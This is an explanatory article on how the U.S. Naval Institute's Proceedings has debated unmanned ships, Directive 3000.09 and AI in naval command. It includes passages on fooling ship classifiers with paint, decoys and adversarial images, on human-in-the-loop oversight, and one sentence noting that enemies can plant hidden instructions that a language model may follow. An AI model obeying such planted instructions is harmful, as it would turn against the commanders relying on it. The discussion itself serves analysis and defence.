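# U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings on artificial intelligence and naval autonomy

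## What Proceedings is and who writes in it

*Proceedings* is the monthly magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, a private, non-profit association in Annapolis, Maryland. It first appeared in 1874 and is one of the oldest continuously published magazines in the United States. Most of its articles concern the U.S. Navy, the Marine Corps and the Coast Guard, and many argue that one of these services should buy, train or fight differently. Uncrewed ships and artificial intelligence (AI) have become regular subjects of these arguments. Each article expresses its author's opinion, which is not necessarily that of the magazine or the Navy.

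Fifteen naval officers founded the Institute at the Naval Academy on 9 October 1873, when the Navy was in a poor state. It had 671 active warships at the end of the Civil War and 52 five years later, according to an anniversary speech that the U.S. Naval Institute (2023) printed. Members met once a month to read and discuss professional papers. Russell recounts in *Seventy-Five Years of Progressive Naval Thinking* that the papers accumulated fast enough for the Institute's secretary, a professor at the Academy, to distribute a first collection within months. The magazine is called *Proceedings* because it began as the printed proceedings of a discussion society.

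The Institute has no official or funding tie to the Navy or the Academy, although its headquarters stand on Academy grounds with permission Congress granted in 1936. The speaker at the 2023 anniversary called it "not a house organ". That is the Institute's view of itself, and its legal separation is easier to establish than its independence of thought. Its first president, John Worden, was Superintendent of the Naval Academy at the time. Today a retired admiral chairs the board, a retired rear admiral is publisher and a retired captain edits the magazine. The Institute's website describes a foundation, dating from 1992, that accepts gifts from corporations and individuals. The lack of Navy funding therefore does not show whether firms that sell to the Navy have any influence.

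An episode from 1899 gives some idea of how the separation worked. Lieutenant Carlos Calkins published an account in Proceedings of the battle of Manila Bay, which Admiral George Dewey had won the year before. Dewey complained that parts of it disagreed with his official reports, and wanted the Navy Department to ask the Institute to print those reports in its next issue. According to Russell, the Institute printed both the reports and Dewey's letter of complaint.

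### The authors and the limits on them

By a rough estimate, serving and reserve personnel write a third of the articles, retired personnel another third and civilians the rest. The serving authors have often been junior. Ernest King and Chester Nimitz, who both later led the Navy, wrote for the magazine as lieutenants, and so did Hyman Rickover, later the head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion program. Senior officers write for it too. In January 2015 three admirals used it to set out distributed lethality, the idea of arming more ships and spreading them out. The author's note at the foot of an article is worth reading because an admiral with a staff and a budget may be announcing something the Navy already intends to do, while a lieutenant making the same proposal is usually trying to get attention for it.

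Serving officers also write under restrictions. Russell dates these to the early twentieth century, when equipment grew more complex and security regulations barred a magazine that anyone could buy from covering new weapons. Officials sometimes interfered even when secrecy was not the evident reason. In 1962, for example, the Department of Defense stopped a Marine lieutenant colonel from submitting an article about a thirteen-year-old proposal to merge Marine aviation into the Air Force. In the debate over AI and unmanned vessels, people who have seen classified test results cannot publish them, and authors who write freely about how well a system performs mostly rely on publicly available figures.

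The Institute has used prizes to encourage debate almost since its founding. Its first essay contest, announced in June 1878, offered the winner a gold medal, life membership and $100. The early contests each had a set subject, usually a controversial one, and the judges included the president of Harvard and a serving Secretary of State. Alfred Thayer Mahan, later the best-known American writer on sea power, won only an honorable mention in the first contest. Entrants did not have to be American officers, and the British historian William Laird Clowes won in 1892 with an essay on torpedo boats. More recently, the analyst Frank Hoffman wrote a prize essay on AI. Winning a prize does not mean that the Navy agreed with the essay.

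It is harder to judge how much an article can change. The magazine's most celebrated success is the Naval War College. In the 1880s Commodore Stephen Luce used *Proceedings* to propose an advanced school for officers at Newport, Rhode Island, and in October 1884 the Secretary of the Navy ordered the college established on the site Luce had recommended, with Luce as its president. Russell calls the order a direct result of the article. But Luce was a senior officer who had been pressing for reform behind the scenes for years, and most of the prize essayists had also asked for such a school. The article may have secured the decision, or Luce may have been winning his campaign anyway. Any claim that *Proceedings* moved the Navy toward unmanned vessels is open to the same doubt.

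### One Institute, several outlets

Besides *Proceedings*, the Institute publishes books through the Naval Institute Press, which dates from 1898. They include *The Bluejacket's Manual*, the handbook that every Navy recruit receives. A second magazine, *Naval History*, has taken most of the historical articles since 1987. The Institute also has a blog, a podcast and a news service, USNI News, which was founded in 2012 and covers defense daily. Unlike USNI News stories, which are reporting, *Proceedings* articles usually argue for a position under the author's name.

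The U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, blog and news site are easy to confuse. *Don't Be Afraid of the Robots*, a July 2019 post on the blog, urged the Navy to adopt autonomous systems faster and to settle ethical policy as it did so, rather than delay their use. The post is as long as a magazine article and structured like one, and its 46 footnotes include one to a *Proceedings* article and another to a USNI News story. But it appeared on the blog, so it is wrong to cite it as a *Proceedings* article. Some of its evidence also needs care. It compares the $23 million price of *Sea Hunter*, then a test vessel, with that of a littoral combat ship, a finished warship costing about twenty times as much, and one footnote gives the date as 31 February 2019, which does not exist. The quickest way to identify a magazine article online is by its web address, which includes the magazine's name and the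 year and month of issue.

### Unmanned, remotely controlled, autonomous

*Sea Hunter* is an unmanned surface vessel (USV), which operates on the surface of the water with no crew aboard. Its developers wanted a vessel that could stay at sea for 70 days and operate 10,000 nautical miles from its home port. The term "unmanned" (many authors prefer "uncrewed") doesn't specify who or what is steering. The same vessel can operate under remote control and navigate autonomously on the same day. Under remote control, a person ashore sets the rudder and throttle over a radio link. When the vessel navigates autonomously, its own software picks the course and keeps clear of other traffic.

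Autonomy, a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one, is therefore best described for each task rather than for a whole ship. Suppose the Navy put missiles on *Sea Hunter*. The vessel might navigate across an ocean by itself while a person kept complete control of the missiles. With a *human in the loop*, the software could detect a hostile ship and prepare to attack it, but would launch only after a person approved. With a *human on the loop*, the software would choose the target and launch by itself while a person watched and could stop it. The person could intervene only with a working link and enough time to react. If an enemy jammed the link, the human would be out of the loop unless the designers had programmed the weapon to hold fire in that case.

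Authors use these words differently. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that "autonomous weapons" still had no settled meaning and that writers routinely conflated the narrower terms. The closest thing to an official vocabulary is a Pentagon policy document.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in November 2012 and replaced it with a revised version on 25 January 2023. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised directive, distinguishes weapon systems by who selects the target. An *autonomous* weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention once a person has activated it. It is *operator-supervised* if a person can step in and end the engagement, which roughly corresponds to a human on the loop. A *semi-autonomous*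 system engages only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.

The directive counts "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as a specific group, but it does not count a general class or type of target as one. If an operator picks out one flotilla and sends a weapon against it, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if it homes in without further help. A weapon ordered to find and sink any ship of a certain type is autonomous.

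The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a human in the loop, and people inside the military have misread it. In 2021 an Army colonel working on defenses against drones said that existing policy required a person to authorize the engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called him "simply wrong". The 2023 revision contains no such rule either, and Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of it, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. Yet *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a NOTUS news article on the 2026 revision, cites a defense official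 who said that the directive always keeps a human in the loop. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where, when and against what to switch the weapon on. The real ethical dispute is whether that is enough, and an author who assumes that the directive has settled it is mistaken.

The directive does require three officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request the operator's input.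 They also check for realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, a completed legal review, and a way to reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets, or the operating environment can require a new review of an approved weapon.

The exceptions matter a good deal to a navy:

- Unarmed platforms fall outside the directive, so *Sea Hunter* could cross the Pacific by itself, without weapons, and never come under it. Mines are outside it too.
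- Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review.
- Nor do operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack, provided that they fire at equipment and not at people. Ships' automatic guns against incoming missiles are the familiar case.
- A similar exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend an unmanned vessel on deployment.

Weapons in the exempt groups must still pass testing and legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders have little way to tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon.

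The policy came up for revision again in 2026. On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. (The memorandum uses the title Secretary of War, since the department took "Department of War" as a secondary name in September 2025.) A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the dangers of a hurried rewrite and asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the room for human judgment (Gallego, 2026). A Senate panel also approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though a panel's approval does not make them law.

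The 90 days ended in early September, and the 2023 version appears to be the latest public one. On 23 September Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, an article in the online journal War on the Rocks, still described its senior review as current practice. They also explained why the review is under strain. Forces in the field have good reason to retrain a machine-learning model on fresh data, but even a small change in the data can alter the model's behavior in ways that are hard to trace, and testing the new version may take longer than building the next one. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside the companies, so that review runs alongside development without loosening the rules. This addresses delay better than it addresses Gallego's worry, because advisers whom a company can choose not to consult can't replace an official with the power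 to refuse approval.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* objects instead that the directive covers too little. It argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, whichever drone or missile carries out the strike. On that view, some of the tools that *Proceedings* authors discuss as aids to a commander would need the same scrutiny as an armed robot.

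The Pentagon is organizing to field unmanned weapons in much larger numbers. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) obtained a 30 November memo that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin initial operations, and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

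## Whether the Navy should rely on ships without crews

The argument for unmanned vessels usually starts from a shortage of ships. The U.S. Navy had 594 in 1987, according to Defense.info's *The U.S. Navy's New “Hybrid Fleet” Concept* (2025). By May 2026 it had about 280 and China about 400, as Galdorisi noted in *Building the Navy-After-Next* (2026). Sam Tangredi, a retired captain who holds a chair at the Naval War College, argued in the January 2023 *Proceedings* article *Bigger Fleets Win* that a navy outnumbered in this way loses wars.

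### Counting fleets

*Expert's warning to US Navy on China* (Lendon, 2023) reports that Tangredi looked at 28 naval wars, from the Greco-Persian Wars of about 500 BC to the proxy conflicts of the Cold War. He chose wars in which, in his assessment, fighting at sea contributed substantially to the outcome, and he counted a side as the winner if it achieved its war aims. By his count, the larger fleet won 25 of the 28. Smaller fleets with better technology won the other three: the Byzantines against various enemies until about the year 1000, the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean in the sixteenth century, and the British East India Company and several European nations against China in the nineteenth.

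The count of 25 to 3 is less clear-cut than it seems. Elsewhere in the article, Tangredi writes that the side with superior numbers won all the other wars or, where the fleets were equal, the side with superior strategy or leadership did. Some of the 25 therefore seem to have been wars between fleets of similar size, which can't show that size decides the outcome. The effect of a large fleet is also hard to separate from the effect of the wealth that built it. The United States and Japan each entered the Second World War with eight aircraft carriers. Japan then built 18 more and the United States 144, and the American industry that built them would have been a great advantage in any case.

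Fleet size also fails to explain the outcome of some battles. At Savo Island in August 1942, a Japanese force routed a larger Allied one that had radar. Severini and Biddle used the battle as one of their two cases in *Technology, Behavior, and Effectiveness in Naval Warfare* (2026). In *The Limits of Naval Technology Alone* (2026), they cited organization and doctrine as further causes of victory. Tangredi could fairly answer that he was counting wars, not single battles, and that a navy with ships to spare can survive a defeat like Savo Island.

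His other argument is mathematical and stronger. The naval tactician Wayne Hughes modeled missile combat with salvo equations. Suppose Blue has *B* ships that each fire *b* accurate missiles, and Red has *R* ships that can each shoot down *d* missiles and stop fighting after *s* hits. One Blue salvo then disables (*bB* − *dR*) / *s* Red ships. If Blue has ten ships with two missiles each and Red has five ships with four each, both sides fire 20 missiles. Suppose also that every ship can shoot down one missile and stops fighting after two hits. Red stops five missiles and takes 15 hits, more than enough to disable all five of its ships. Blue stops ten missiles, takes ten hits and still has five ships. Doubling the number of ships helps more than doubling the firepower of each one, because every extra ship also adds defenses and can absorb hits.

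The result holds only if the extra hulls are equivalent to the others, and small unmanned vessels mostly aren't. If five of Blue's ten ships are boats that carry only sensors, Blue fires 10 missiles instead of 20, and Red loses two or three ships instead of all five. The boats might still draw some of Red's fire, and they would help Blue find Red first. Tangredi counts better scouting among the advantages of a large fleet. *Bigger Fleets Win* never mentions unmanned vessels. Its point about scouting carries over to them fairly easily, but its historical count does not, because all the fleets in it had crews.

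Tangredi took up the question fourteen months later, in an essay that won first prize in the Institute's general contest. Tangredi (2024), in *Replicate Ordnance, Not Cheap Drones*, denied that cheap drones could offset China's numbers. His target was Replicator, a Pentagon program announced in August 2023 to field thousands of expendable autonomous systems within two years. He argued that these were mainly sensors with little range, and that they would draw money and attention away from anti-ship missiles and sea mines. He thought 10,000 modern mines would do more to deter an invasion of Taiwan, and was content for Orca, a large unmanned submarine, to lay them. So he objects to small payloads and short ranges more than to the absence of a crew. (His chair is named after Leidos, which makes unmanned vessels, so he was hardly writing to please a sponsor.)

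Part of the difficulty is deciding which unmanned vessels to count as ships. *Ships or Munitions?*, a War on the Rocks article summarized by the naval news digest NOSI, separates unmanned vessels that resemble ships from those that resemble munitions. A boat that explodes against its target is closer to a missile, so adding it to the fleet total makes little sense. The Navy had not settled the matter by April 2026, when Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, its director of surface warfare, told senators that it was trying to devise a new measure of combat power and was "struggling with that". His testimony is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing transcript, *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026).

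### More hulls, fewer sailors at risk

Advocates of a hybrid fleet want to add unmanned vessels to a fleet of crewed warships, and few propose replacing the warships. In February 2022 Admiral Michael Gilday, then head of the Navy, set a goal of 500 ships, 150 of them unmanned, The Cipher Brief recounts. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the U.S. commander in the Indo-Pacific, explained the Navy's emphasis on large numbers of robotic systems in a *Proceedings* article, according to Defense.info. Axios reported in *U.S. Navy leaders agree* (2025) that Vice Admiral Fred Kacher, the commander of the Seventh Fleet, recalled in February 2025 that people once thought precision might be the new mass, but said he now believed that "mass is the new mass".

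The second argument for unmanned ships is that no crew dies if the enemy sinks one. SLDinfo's *The U.S. Navy and the “Hybrid Fleet”* (2025) proposes sending unmanned vessels into waters that enemy missiles cover while crewed ships costing billions stay out of range.

The same reasoning applies to unarmed work such as search and rescue. The hardest objections to armed vessels don't apply there, because a rescue drone doesn't have to survive an enemy. Two Coast Guard ensigns, Merrill Magowan and Travis Moore, argued for using unmanned systems in rescue work in "How Unmanned Systems Can Improve SAR" (*Proceedings*, August 2025). The article won second prize in that year's Coast Guard contest, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Naval Institute Essay Contest Winners*. A July 2023 *Proceedings* article on drones and AI in rescue work warned that the aircraft would help only if the Coast Guard also paid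 for training, infrastructure and a department to manage them. In February 2025, the service tested unmanned boats and aircraft near St. Thomas on tasks that included recovering a person from the water, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Research and Development Center evaluates unmanned search and rescue capabilities*.

The savings are harder to judge. Rebecca Gassler, who heads the Navy's purchasing of robotic systems, told the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing that about $6.2 billion would pay for roughly 70 medium USVs, including upkeep. That is about $89 million each, compared with around $460 million to build a littoral combat ship. But Gassler assumed the Navy would replace the USVs after five years, so each would cost about $18 million a year. The purchase price of a littoral combat ship, spread over a planned life of 25 years, comes to about the same. The ship's crew, fuel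 and repairs are extra, so the USV is still cheaper to own, though it does much less. Gassler said the USVs might last longer than five years. Trinque did not know whether their price would fall.

These figures also affect whether the fleet can afford to lose such vessels. In his 2023 article, Tangredi warned against building ships merely to use up the enemy's missiles, because a missile costs so much less than a ship. An anti-ship missile costs a few million dollars, so an enemy would gladly trade one for a medium USV. The trade favors the Navy if the missile instead destroys a small explosive boat costing a few hundred thousand dollars. For the larger vessels, the argument that the Navy can bear losses is strong when it concerns lives but much weaker when it concerns money.

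### Running for weeks without repair

The most detailed doubts about machinery appeared outside *Proceedings*, in two War on the Rocks articles by Jonathan Panter, a former surface warfare officer, and Johnathan Falcone, then chief engineer aboard a littoral combat ship. The Navy designed that class for a core crew of 40, compared with 176 on the frigates it was to replace. *The Unplanned Costs of an Unmanned Fleet* (Panter and Falcone, 2021) treats the littoral combat ship as the closest thing to a trial of unmanned warships. The Navy had promised that smaller crews would make ships cheaper and so allow it to have more of them.

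In practice the work moved ashore. Sailors were supposed to operate the equipment while contractors maintained it, and the manufacturers kept the manuals, parts and tools to themselves. The core crew grew by a quarter and the number of support staff ashore tripled. On one version of the ship, repeated engine faults went unnoticed because there were too few people to inspect the machinery. The Navy cut its planned purchase from 55 ships to 32. Over time the crews learned to make some repairs, partly by watching the contractors, but a ship without a crew would have no sailors aboard to learn this way.

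*Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships* (Panter and Falcone, 2022) explains how a small fault could spread on an unmanned vessel. The computers that monitor the vessel's generators and cooling pumps also need electricity and cooling. If weed clogs a seawater intake on a crewed ship, a sailor notices the change in pressure and clears it, but on an unmanned vessel the cooling weakens, a computer overheats, and the vessel may lose the equipment that would have reported the problem. If it does report by radio, an enemy can use the signal to find it. Panter and Falcone expect unmanned vessels to fail sooner than crewed ones with the same machinery. Crewed ships would then need spare capacity to take over jobs such as hunting submarines. A fleet that had put its sensors on unmanned vessels might also lose those sensors before it lost its missiles, which would tempt a commander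 to fire early.

Congress had a similar worry, and a 2021 law barred the large USV from formal development until the Navy had run its engine machinery for 720 hours without anyone touching it. A diesel generator passed in 2023, according to *U.S. Navy Successfully Completes Large Unmanned Surface Vessel Testing Milestone* (2023), from NAVSEA, the command that buys the Navy's ships. Inside Defense's *Navy completes congressionally mandated USV engine testing on six systems* reports six systems in total, the last tested in Utah between June and September. The Navy announced the end of the series in December 2024, in a statement carried by Seapower (2024).

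Six passes are evidence that a marine diesel can run for a month unattended. But in 2021 the Office of Naval Research was looking for 4,000 hours, more than five months, without scheduled maintenance. The rules also called for a land-based test, as Marine Link explains, so the engines didn't have to run on a rolling deck or with clogged intakes. By comparison, Panter and Falcone recount that a broken generator coupling ended the first attempt by IBM's unmanned research ship *Mayflower* to cross the Atlantic. The second attempt succeeded in 2022 despite electrical power problems, with a team ashore monitoring the ship throughout.

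When Senator Tim Kaine asked at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing what the Navy had learned from the littoral combat ship, Trinque blamed the ship's problems on introducing too many new things at once: two new types of ship, new systems for them and a new way of swapping those systems. This time the Navy wants suppliers to fit existing equipment into standard shipping containers, which will draw power, cooling water and data from the vessel. That is a good answer on swapping equipment, but it doesn't solve the maintenance problem, because a container of working sensors is useless once the vessel's power or cooling fails. The planned five-year life may be a better answer, since a vessel that the Navy soon replaces needs fewer overhauls. Panter and Falcone themselves accept that leaving out the crew can make sense for a narrow job that only complex equipment can do.

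### From the Black Sea to the Pacific

The advocates' best evidence from combat comes from Ukraine, which has pushed the Russian fleet out of its forward base at Sevastopol with almost no navy. It is less certain how much of this its drone boats achieved. CSIS's *The Future of Seapower* attributes six Russian surface losses to missiles and two to one-way drones, while Defense One's *Why the US can't copy Ukraine's robot navy* (2026) credits sea drones with at least eight warships in 2023 and 2024. The totals may differ because CSIS counted only major ships. In the best-known attack, on 1 February 2024, a swarm of Magura V5 boats sank the missile corvette *Ivanovets*. Each boat was 5.5 meters long and carried 320 kilograms of payload, and Tangredi thought them more like cruise missiles than cheap drones.

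Russia then adapted by stepping up helicopter patrols, jamming signals and attacking the boats' command links, and Ukraine responded with fiber-optic links, backup navigation and software that recognizes targets, according to Autonomy Global's *Lessons from the Black Sea*. The torpedo boat is an older precedent. French naval thinkers of the nineteenth century hoped that swarms of these cheap craft would cancel out Britain's larger fleet, but navies found ways to protect their battleships, according to the Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy*.

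Distance is the greater obstacle. Tangredi wrote that the average attack range of Ukraine's one-way aerial drones was seven miles, while a Pacific war might require 700 or 1,700. Rear Admiral Doug Sasse, the Navy's assessment chief, told Defense One that Ukraine can launch from the cover of a wooded shore close to its targets, whereas a boat crossing the Pacific may be under observation the whole way.

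Rear Admiral Michael Mattis, who leads a Navy task force in Europe, partly disagrees. He told Stars and Stripes (2025) that the lessons could apply to the waters around Japan, Taiwan and the northern Philippines, where islands break up the sea. Tangredi concedes that swarms of air and sea drones could do real damage to an invasion force near Taiwan's beaches, although he thinks the battle would already be going badly by then. The two men disagree more about where a war would be fought than about the boats. Mattis's idea would work only if the boats were on the right islands before the shooting started, or if something could carry them there.

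A crewed ship could carry the drones. Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026) reports that in the fall of 2025, aerial and surface drones from the littoral combat ship *Cooperstown* sank the retired frigate *Simpson* in the Atlantic, with command centers ashore coordinating the attack. But the *Simpson* had no crew to defend it, and against China the *Cooperstown* would have to bring its sailors within drone range of the enemy, which gives up much of the safety that unmanned vessels promise.

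The alternative is an unmanned vessel that can make the crossing by itself. Sasse said it would need enough speed to keep up with a carrier group, great range, 30 days' endurance and a low cost. He called these demands "violently opposed" and said that a vessel that met the first three would start to look like a frigate or a destroyer.

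## How far commanders should rely on AI, and who answers for its use of force

A vessel that crosses the Pacific by itself must also identify the ships it meets, and an enemy will try to make it identify them wrongly. A commander ashore faces the same danger when AI sorts reports from satellites and drones. *Proceedings* has published articles about this danger since at least 2017. Sam Tangredi, who also argued for bigger fleets, gave the fullest warning.

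### War, deception and data

In *Sun Tzu Versus AI*, Tangredi (2021) started from the maxim, often credited to Sun Tzu, that all war rests on deception. He reasoned that if deception is the character of war, AI can't change that character. It can process information faster, but the advantage still goes to the side whose information is true.

Tangredi explained that a machine-learning system compares new information with a large store of past examples and looks for an approximate fit, so false information produces a false answer. His example is a shopper who has never played tennis but clicks on racquets and tennis clothes, which leads the retailer's software to profile the shopper as a tennis player. Only a sensor that could detect whether the shopper had ever stepped onto a court would expose the mistake. He therefore thought sensors were a more important investment than algorithms, and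 he believed that China's government understood this, since it was building a network of at least one surveillance camera for every ten people.

The Pentagon hoped to adapt AI from private companies. Tangredi objected that these companies mostly assume their customers and suppliers are not trying to fool them. American forces had also grown used to trustworthy information. Since the 1991 Gulf War they had fought opponents, such as the Taliban and Serbia, that lacked China's and Russia's ability to deceive American sensors on a large scale.

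Tangredi wanted the Pentagon, before paying for any AI system, to ask whether the necessary data would be available in a contested area and whether the system would still be useful if some data were missing or wrong. He also wanted to know whether designers could make it anticipate and identify deception. He thought spending on sensors should match or exceed spending on AI, and that the military should rebuild commercial AI to its own standards.

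Not every strategist accepts the maxim. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, dismissed deception as a last resort, according to a 2019 article in War on the Rocks. But Tangredi's argument requires only that China would try to deceive American forces and would sometimes succeed. His claim that "much of" corporate AI ignored deception is fair but easier to challenge, because spam filters and credit card fraud software deal with deliberate deceivers every day. The Pentagon could learn more from these exceptions than he suggested.

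Tangredi did not oppose military AI. He and George Galdorisi, another retired captain, had edited a 2020 Naval Institute Press book on how AI and related tools "are changing naval warfare," in the words of its subtitle. Hoffman (2022) reviewed it in *Joint Force Quarterly*. A month after the *Proceedings* article, Galdorisi and Tangredi (2021) predicted in *Algorithms of Armageddon* that these tools would probably be the dominant technologies for several decades. Tangredi disagreed with enthusiasts about how deep the change goes. The 2019 post on the U.S. Naval Institute blog, for instance, described autonomous weapons and deep learning as part of a seventh military revolution.

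### How a ship might fool a classifier

A May 2022 article in *Proceedings* discussed the reverse problem of how American ships could deceive Chinese software. It cited the dazzle paint of the First World War, which made it harder for a submarine captain to judge which way a ship was heading. A modern equivalent would target a classifier, the software that assigns each object in an image to a type. If the classifier has learned that warships are gray and container ships are black, blue or green, a navy might disguise a destroyer just by repainting it.

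Small changes can be enough to fool recognition software. Researchers used a few pieces of black tape to make a Tesla read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and others designed glasses frames that led face-recognition software to take the wearer for Brad Pitt. The author proposed patches of paint that would also work from overhead, removable structures to alter a ship's outline, and sounds to mask a submarine. The Navy can't inspect the Chinese software, so its engineers would have to build their best guess at the enemy's classifier, find a disguise that fools it, and hope that the disguise also fools the real one. The author knew of no public research on fooling classifiers that use radar or other electronic signals, which often reveal a ship long before a camera does.

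Paint that hides a warship makes the software miss real targets, while decoy warships make it raise false alarms. Simple arithmetic shows how badly false alarms can overwhelm a commander.

### A thousand contacts

In a hypothetical example, a fleet's sensors detect 1,000 ships, of which 10 are enemy warships. The classifier flags 95 percent of the warships and only 2 percent of the other ships. On average, it flags 9.5 warships and 19.8 of the other 990 ships. Although the classifier seems very accurate, only 9.5 of its 29.3 alarms, about 32 percent, are right, because warships are so rare that even a small error rate among the other ships produces more false alarms than correct ones.

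If 100 of the 990 other ships are decoys and the classifier flags 95 percent of those too, it raises 95 false alarms for decoys and 17.8 for the remaining 890 ships. The share of correct alarms falls to 9.5 out of 122.3, or about 8 percent.

The same example can test Tangredi's advice to buy sensors. Suppose the fleet adds a second sensor of another kind, such as a heat sensor, and counts a contact as a warship only if both flag it. Suppose also that the second sensor is as accurate as the first on both warships and ordinary ships, and that its errors are independent of the first's.

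| Situation | Average alarms | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 29 | 32% |
| 100 decoys | 122 | 8% |
| 100 decoys, and software that never mistakes an ordinary ship for a warship | 105 | 9% |
| 100 decoys, and a second sensor that only 10% of them fool | 19 | 48% |
| 100 decoys, and a second sensor that 95% of them fool | 100 | 9% |

Perfecting the software on ordinary ships barely helps, while a second sensor that sees through most of the decoys raises the share sixfold. This supports Tangredi's priorities. But if the decoys also give off the right heat, the second sensor is almost useless. The fleet therefore needs sensors that are hard to fool with the same trick, which is a narrower recommendation than adding more sensors. Even then, planners who know what information an enemy is looking for can shape the data it collects, according to the Modern War Institute's *Timeless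 Lessons from Cannae to D-Day*. The War on the Rocks article suggested that AI might help those who hide at least as much as those who search.

### What newer AI changes

Language models can now draft plans and compare courses of action, so Tangredi's 2021 description of AI as statistical software that had learned to simulate two human abilities, speech and visual recognition, is out of date. An officer can ask a model how an enemy might have staged a set of reports and which further observation would reveal the deception. This partly answers Tangredi's question about identifying deception, although someone or something still has to make the observation.

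Language models have also brought new weaknesses. An enemy can plant a document with hidden instructions that a model may follow. A model can also invent facts, an error known as a hallucination. Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner, who directs the integration of warfighting systems on the Navy staff, called reducing hallucinations a top priority as the Navy brings AI into its Maritime Operations Centers, the headquarters that direct its forces at sea. She also said that commanders would always remain part of the decision, according to GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy’s Push for Trustworthy AI at the Tactical Edge*.

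### What the commander keeps

Frank Hoffman, a retired Marine lieutenant colonel, is more hopeful than Tangredi about what AI can do for a commander. According to AFCEA, his essay "Naval Leaders Need to Think Fast, Slow and Augmented" won first prize in the Institute's 2025 Innovation for Sea Power contest, which asked how the sea services could integrate new technologies and learn quickly. The title refers to *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book about quick intuition and slower reasoning, to which Hoffman adds a third way of thinking, with help from a machine.

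Hoffman (2026), in *AI and Critical Thinking*, a guest article for the newsletter Futura Doctrina, suggested that a model could warn a commander that an important assumption no longer holds, or keep a running assessment of risk. It could also challenge a consensus that junior officers are reluctant to question. Hoffman expects AI agents to pursue a campaign's objectives alongside people, with the commander as the "dominant partner". He leaves purpose, leadership, empathy and the final judgment to the human.

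An earlier *Proceedings* article gave the machine a smaller role. According to NOSI, it proposed "augmented intelligence" in response to the fear that the military might lose control of armed autonomous systems. Galdorisi explained the term in *Small Wars Journal* in August 2017, urging designers to give the military systems that make an operator more effective rather than completely autonomous ones. On this view, the operator still decides whether to use force. Hoffman's agents would do more of the work between decisions, making it harder to tell which choices the commander had really made.

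Annett and Giordano describe the same difficulty in *Losing the Loop*, an article from the National Defense University. As long as AI only finds patterns and makes recommendations, human judgment remains visible, and others can attribute a decision to the person who made it. Attributing decisions becomes harder as the software acts more independently.

Hoffman's optimism depends on officers who can question AI, and he doubts that the services will have enough of them. He cites a study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University that found chatbots may reduce critical thinking, and he worries that students who rely on them will become officers with "flabby thinking". He admits that more research is needed. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, also wrote that the effect of generative AI on human decision-making was unexplored, although the U.S. Army had been trying the technology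 in planning and command exercises for several years.

Better software may even make the problem worse. People often trust a generally reliable system even when they know it sometimes fails, which is called automation bias. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the Army War College, cites research by Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. After a year without decoys and with better software, operators of the classifier in the example might approve every alarm. Once the decoys arrived and 92 percent of the alarms were false, they might start ignoring the real ones.

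### Whether a person must approve each attack

The clearest case in *Proceedings* for human approval is a July 2019 article on principles for AI, which includes the heading "Always Keep People in the Loop". Its main evidence is an experiment in which researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person could not see the difference, yet software labeled it a gibbon. An enemy could use the same technique against software that tells friend from foe. The author also noted that the systems that learn best often can't explain their conclusions, so an operator may have no warning that a conclusion is wrong.

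Human review works well against tricks of this kind, because the altered picture still looks like a panda to the reviewer. It helps much less against a good inflatable decoy, which fools people too. Reviewers who see only the software's alarms also can't catch a warship that the software has missed. The May 2022 article predicts that reviewers will work this way, because the volume of data will force them to spend more time checking the software's output than looking at the original images.

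Approval also takes time. If an officer needs two minutes to examine each alarm in the example, the 29 alarms take about an hour and the 122 alarms take about four hours. An enemy could use decoys to slow an opponent who insists on human approval, even if the officer eventually identifies every decoy.

The 2019 article allowed an exception to "always". It argued that handing a life-or-death decision entirely to a machine was probably justifiable only when a person could not be expected to process the information and react in time. An incoming missile is the obvious example. As weapons get faster, the exception covers more cases, and it could eventually cover nearly all of them.

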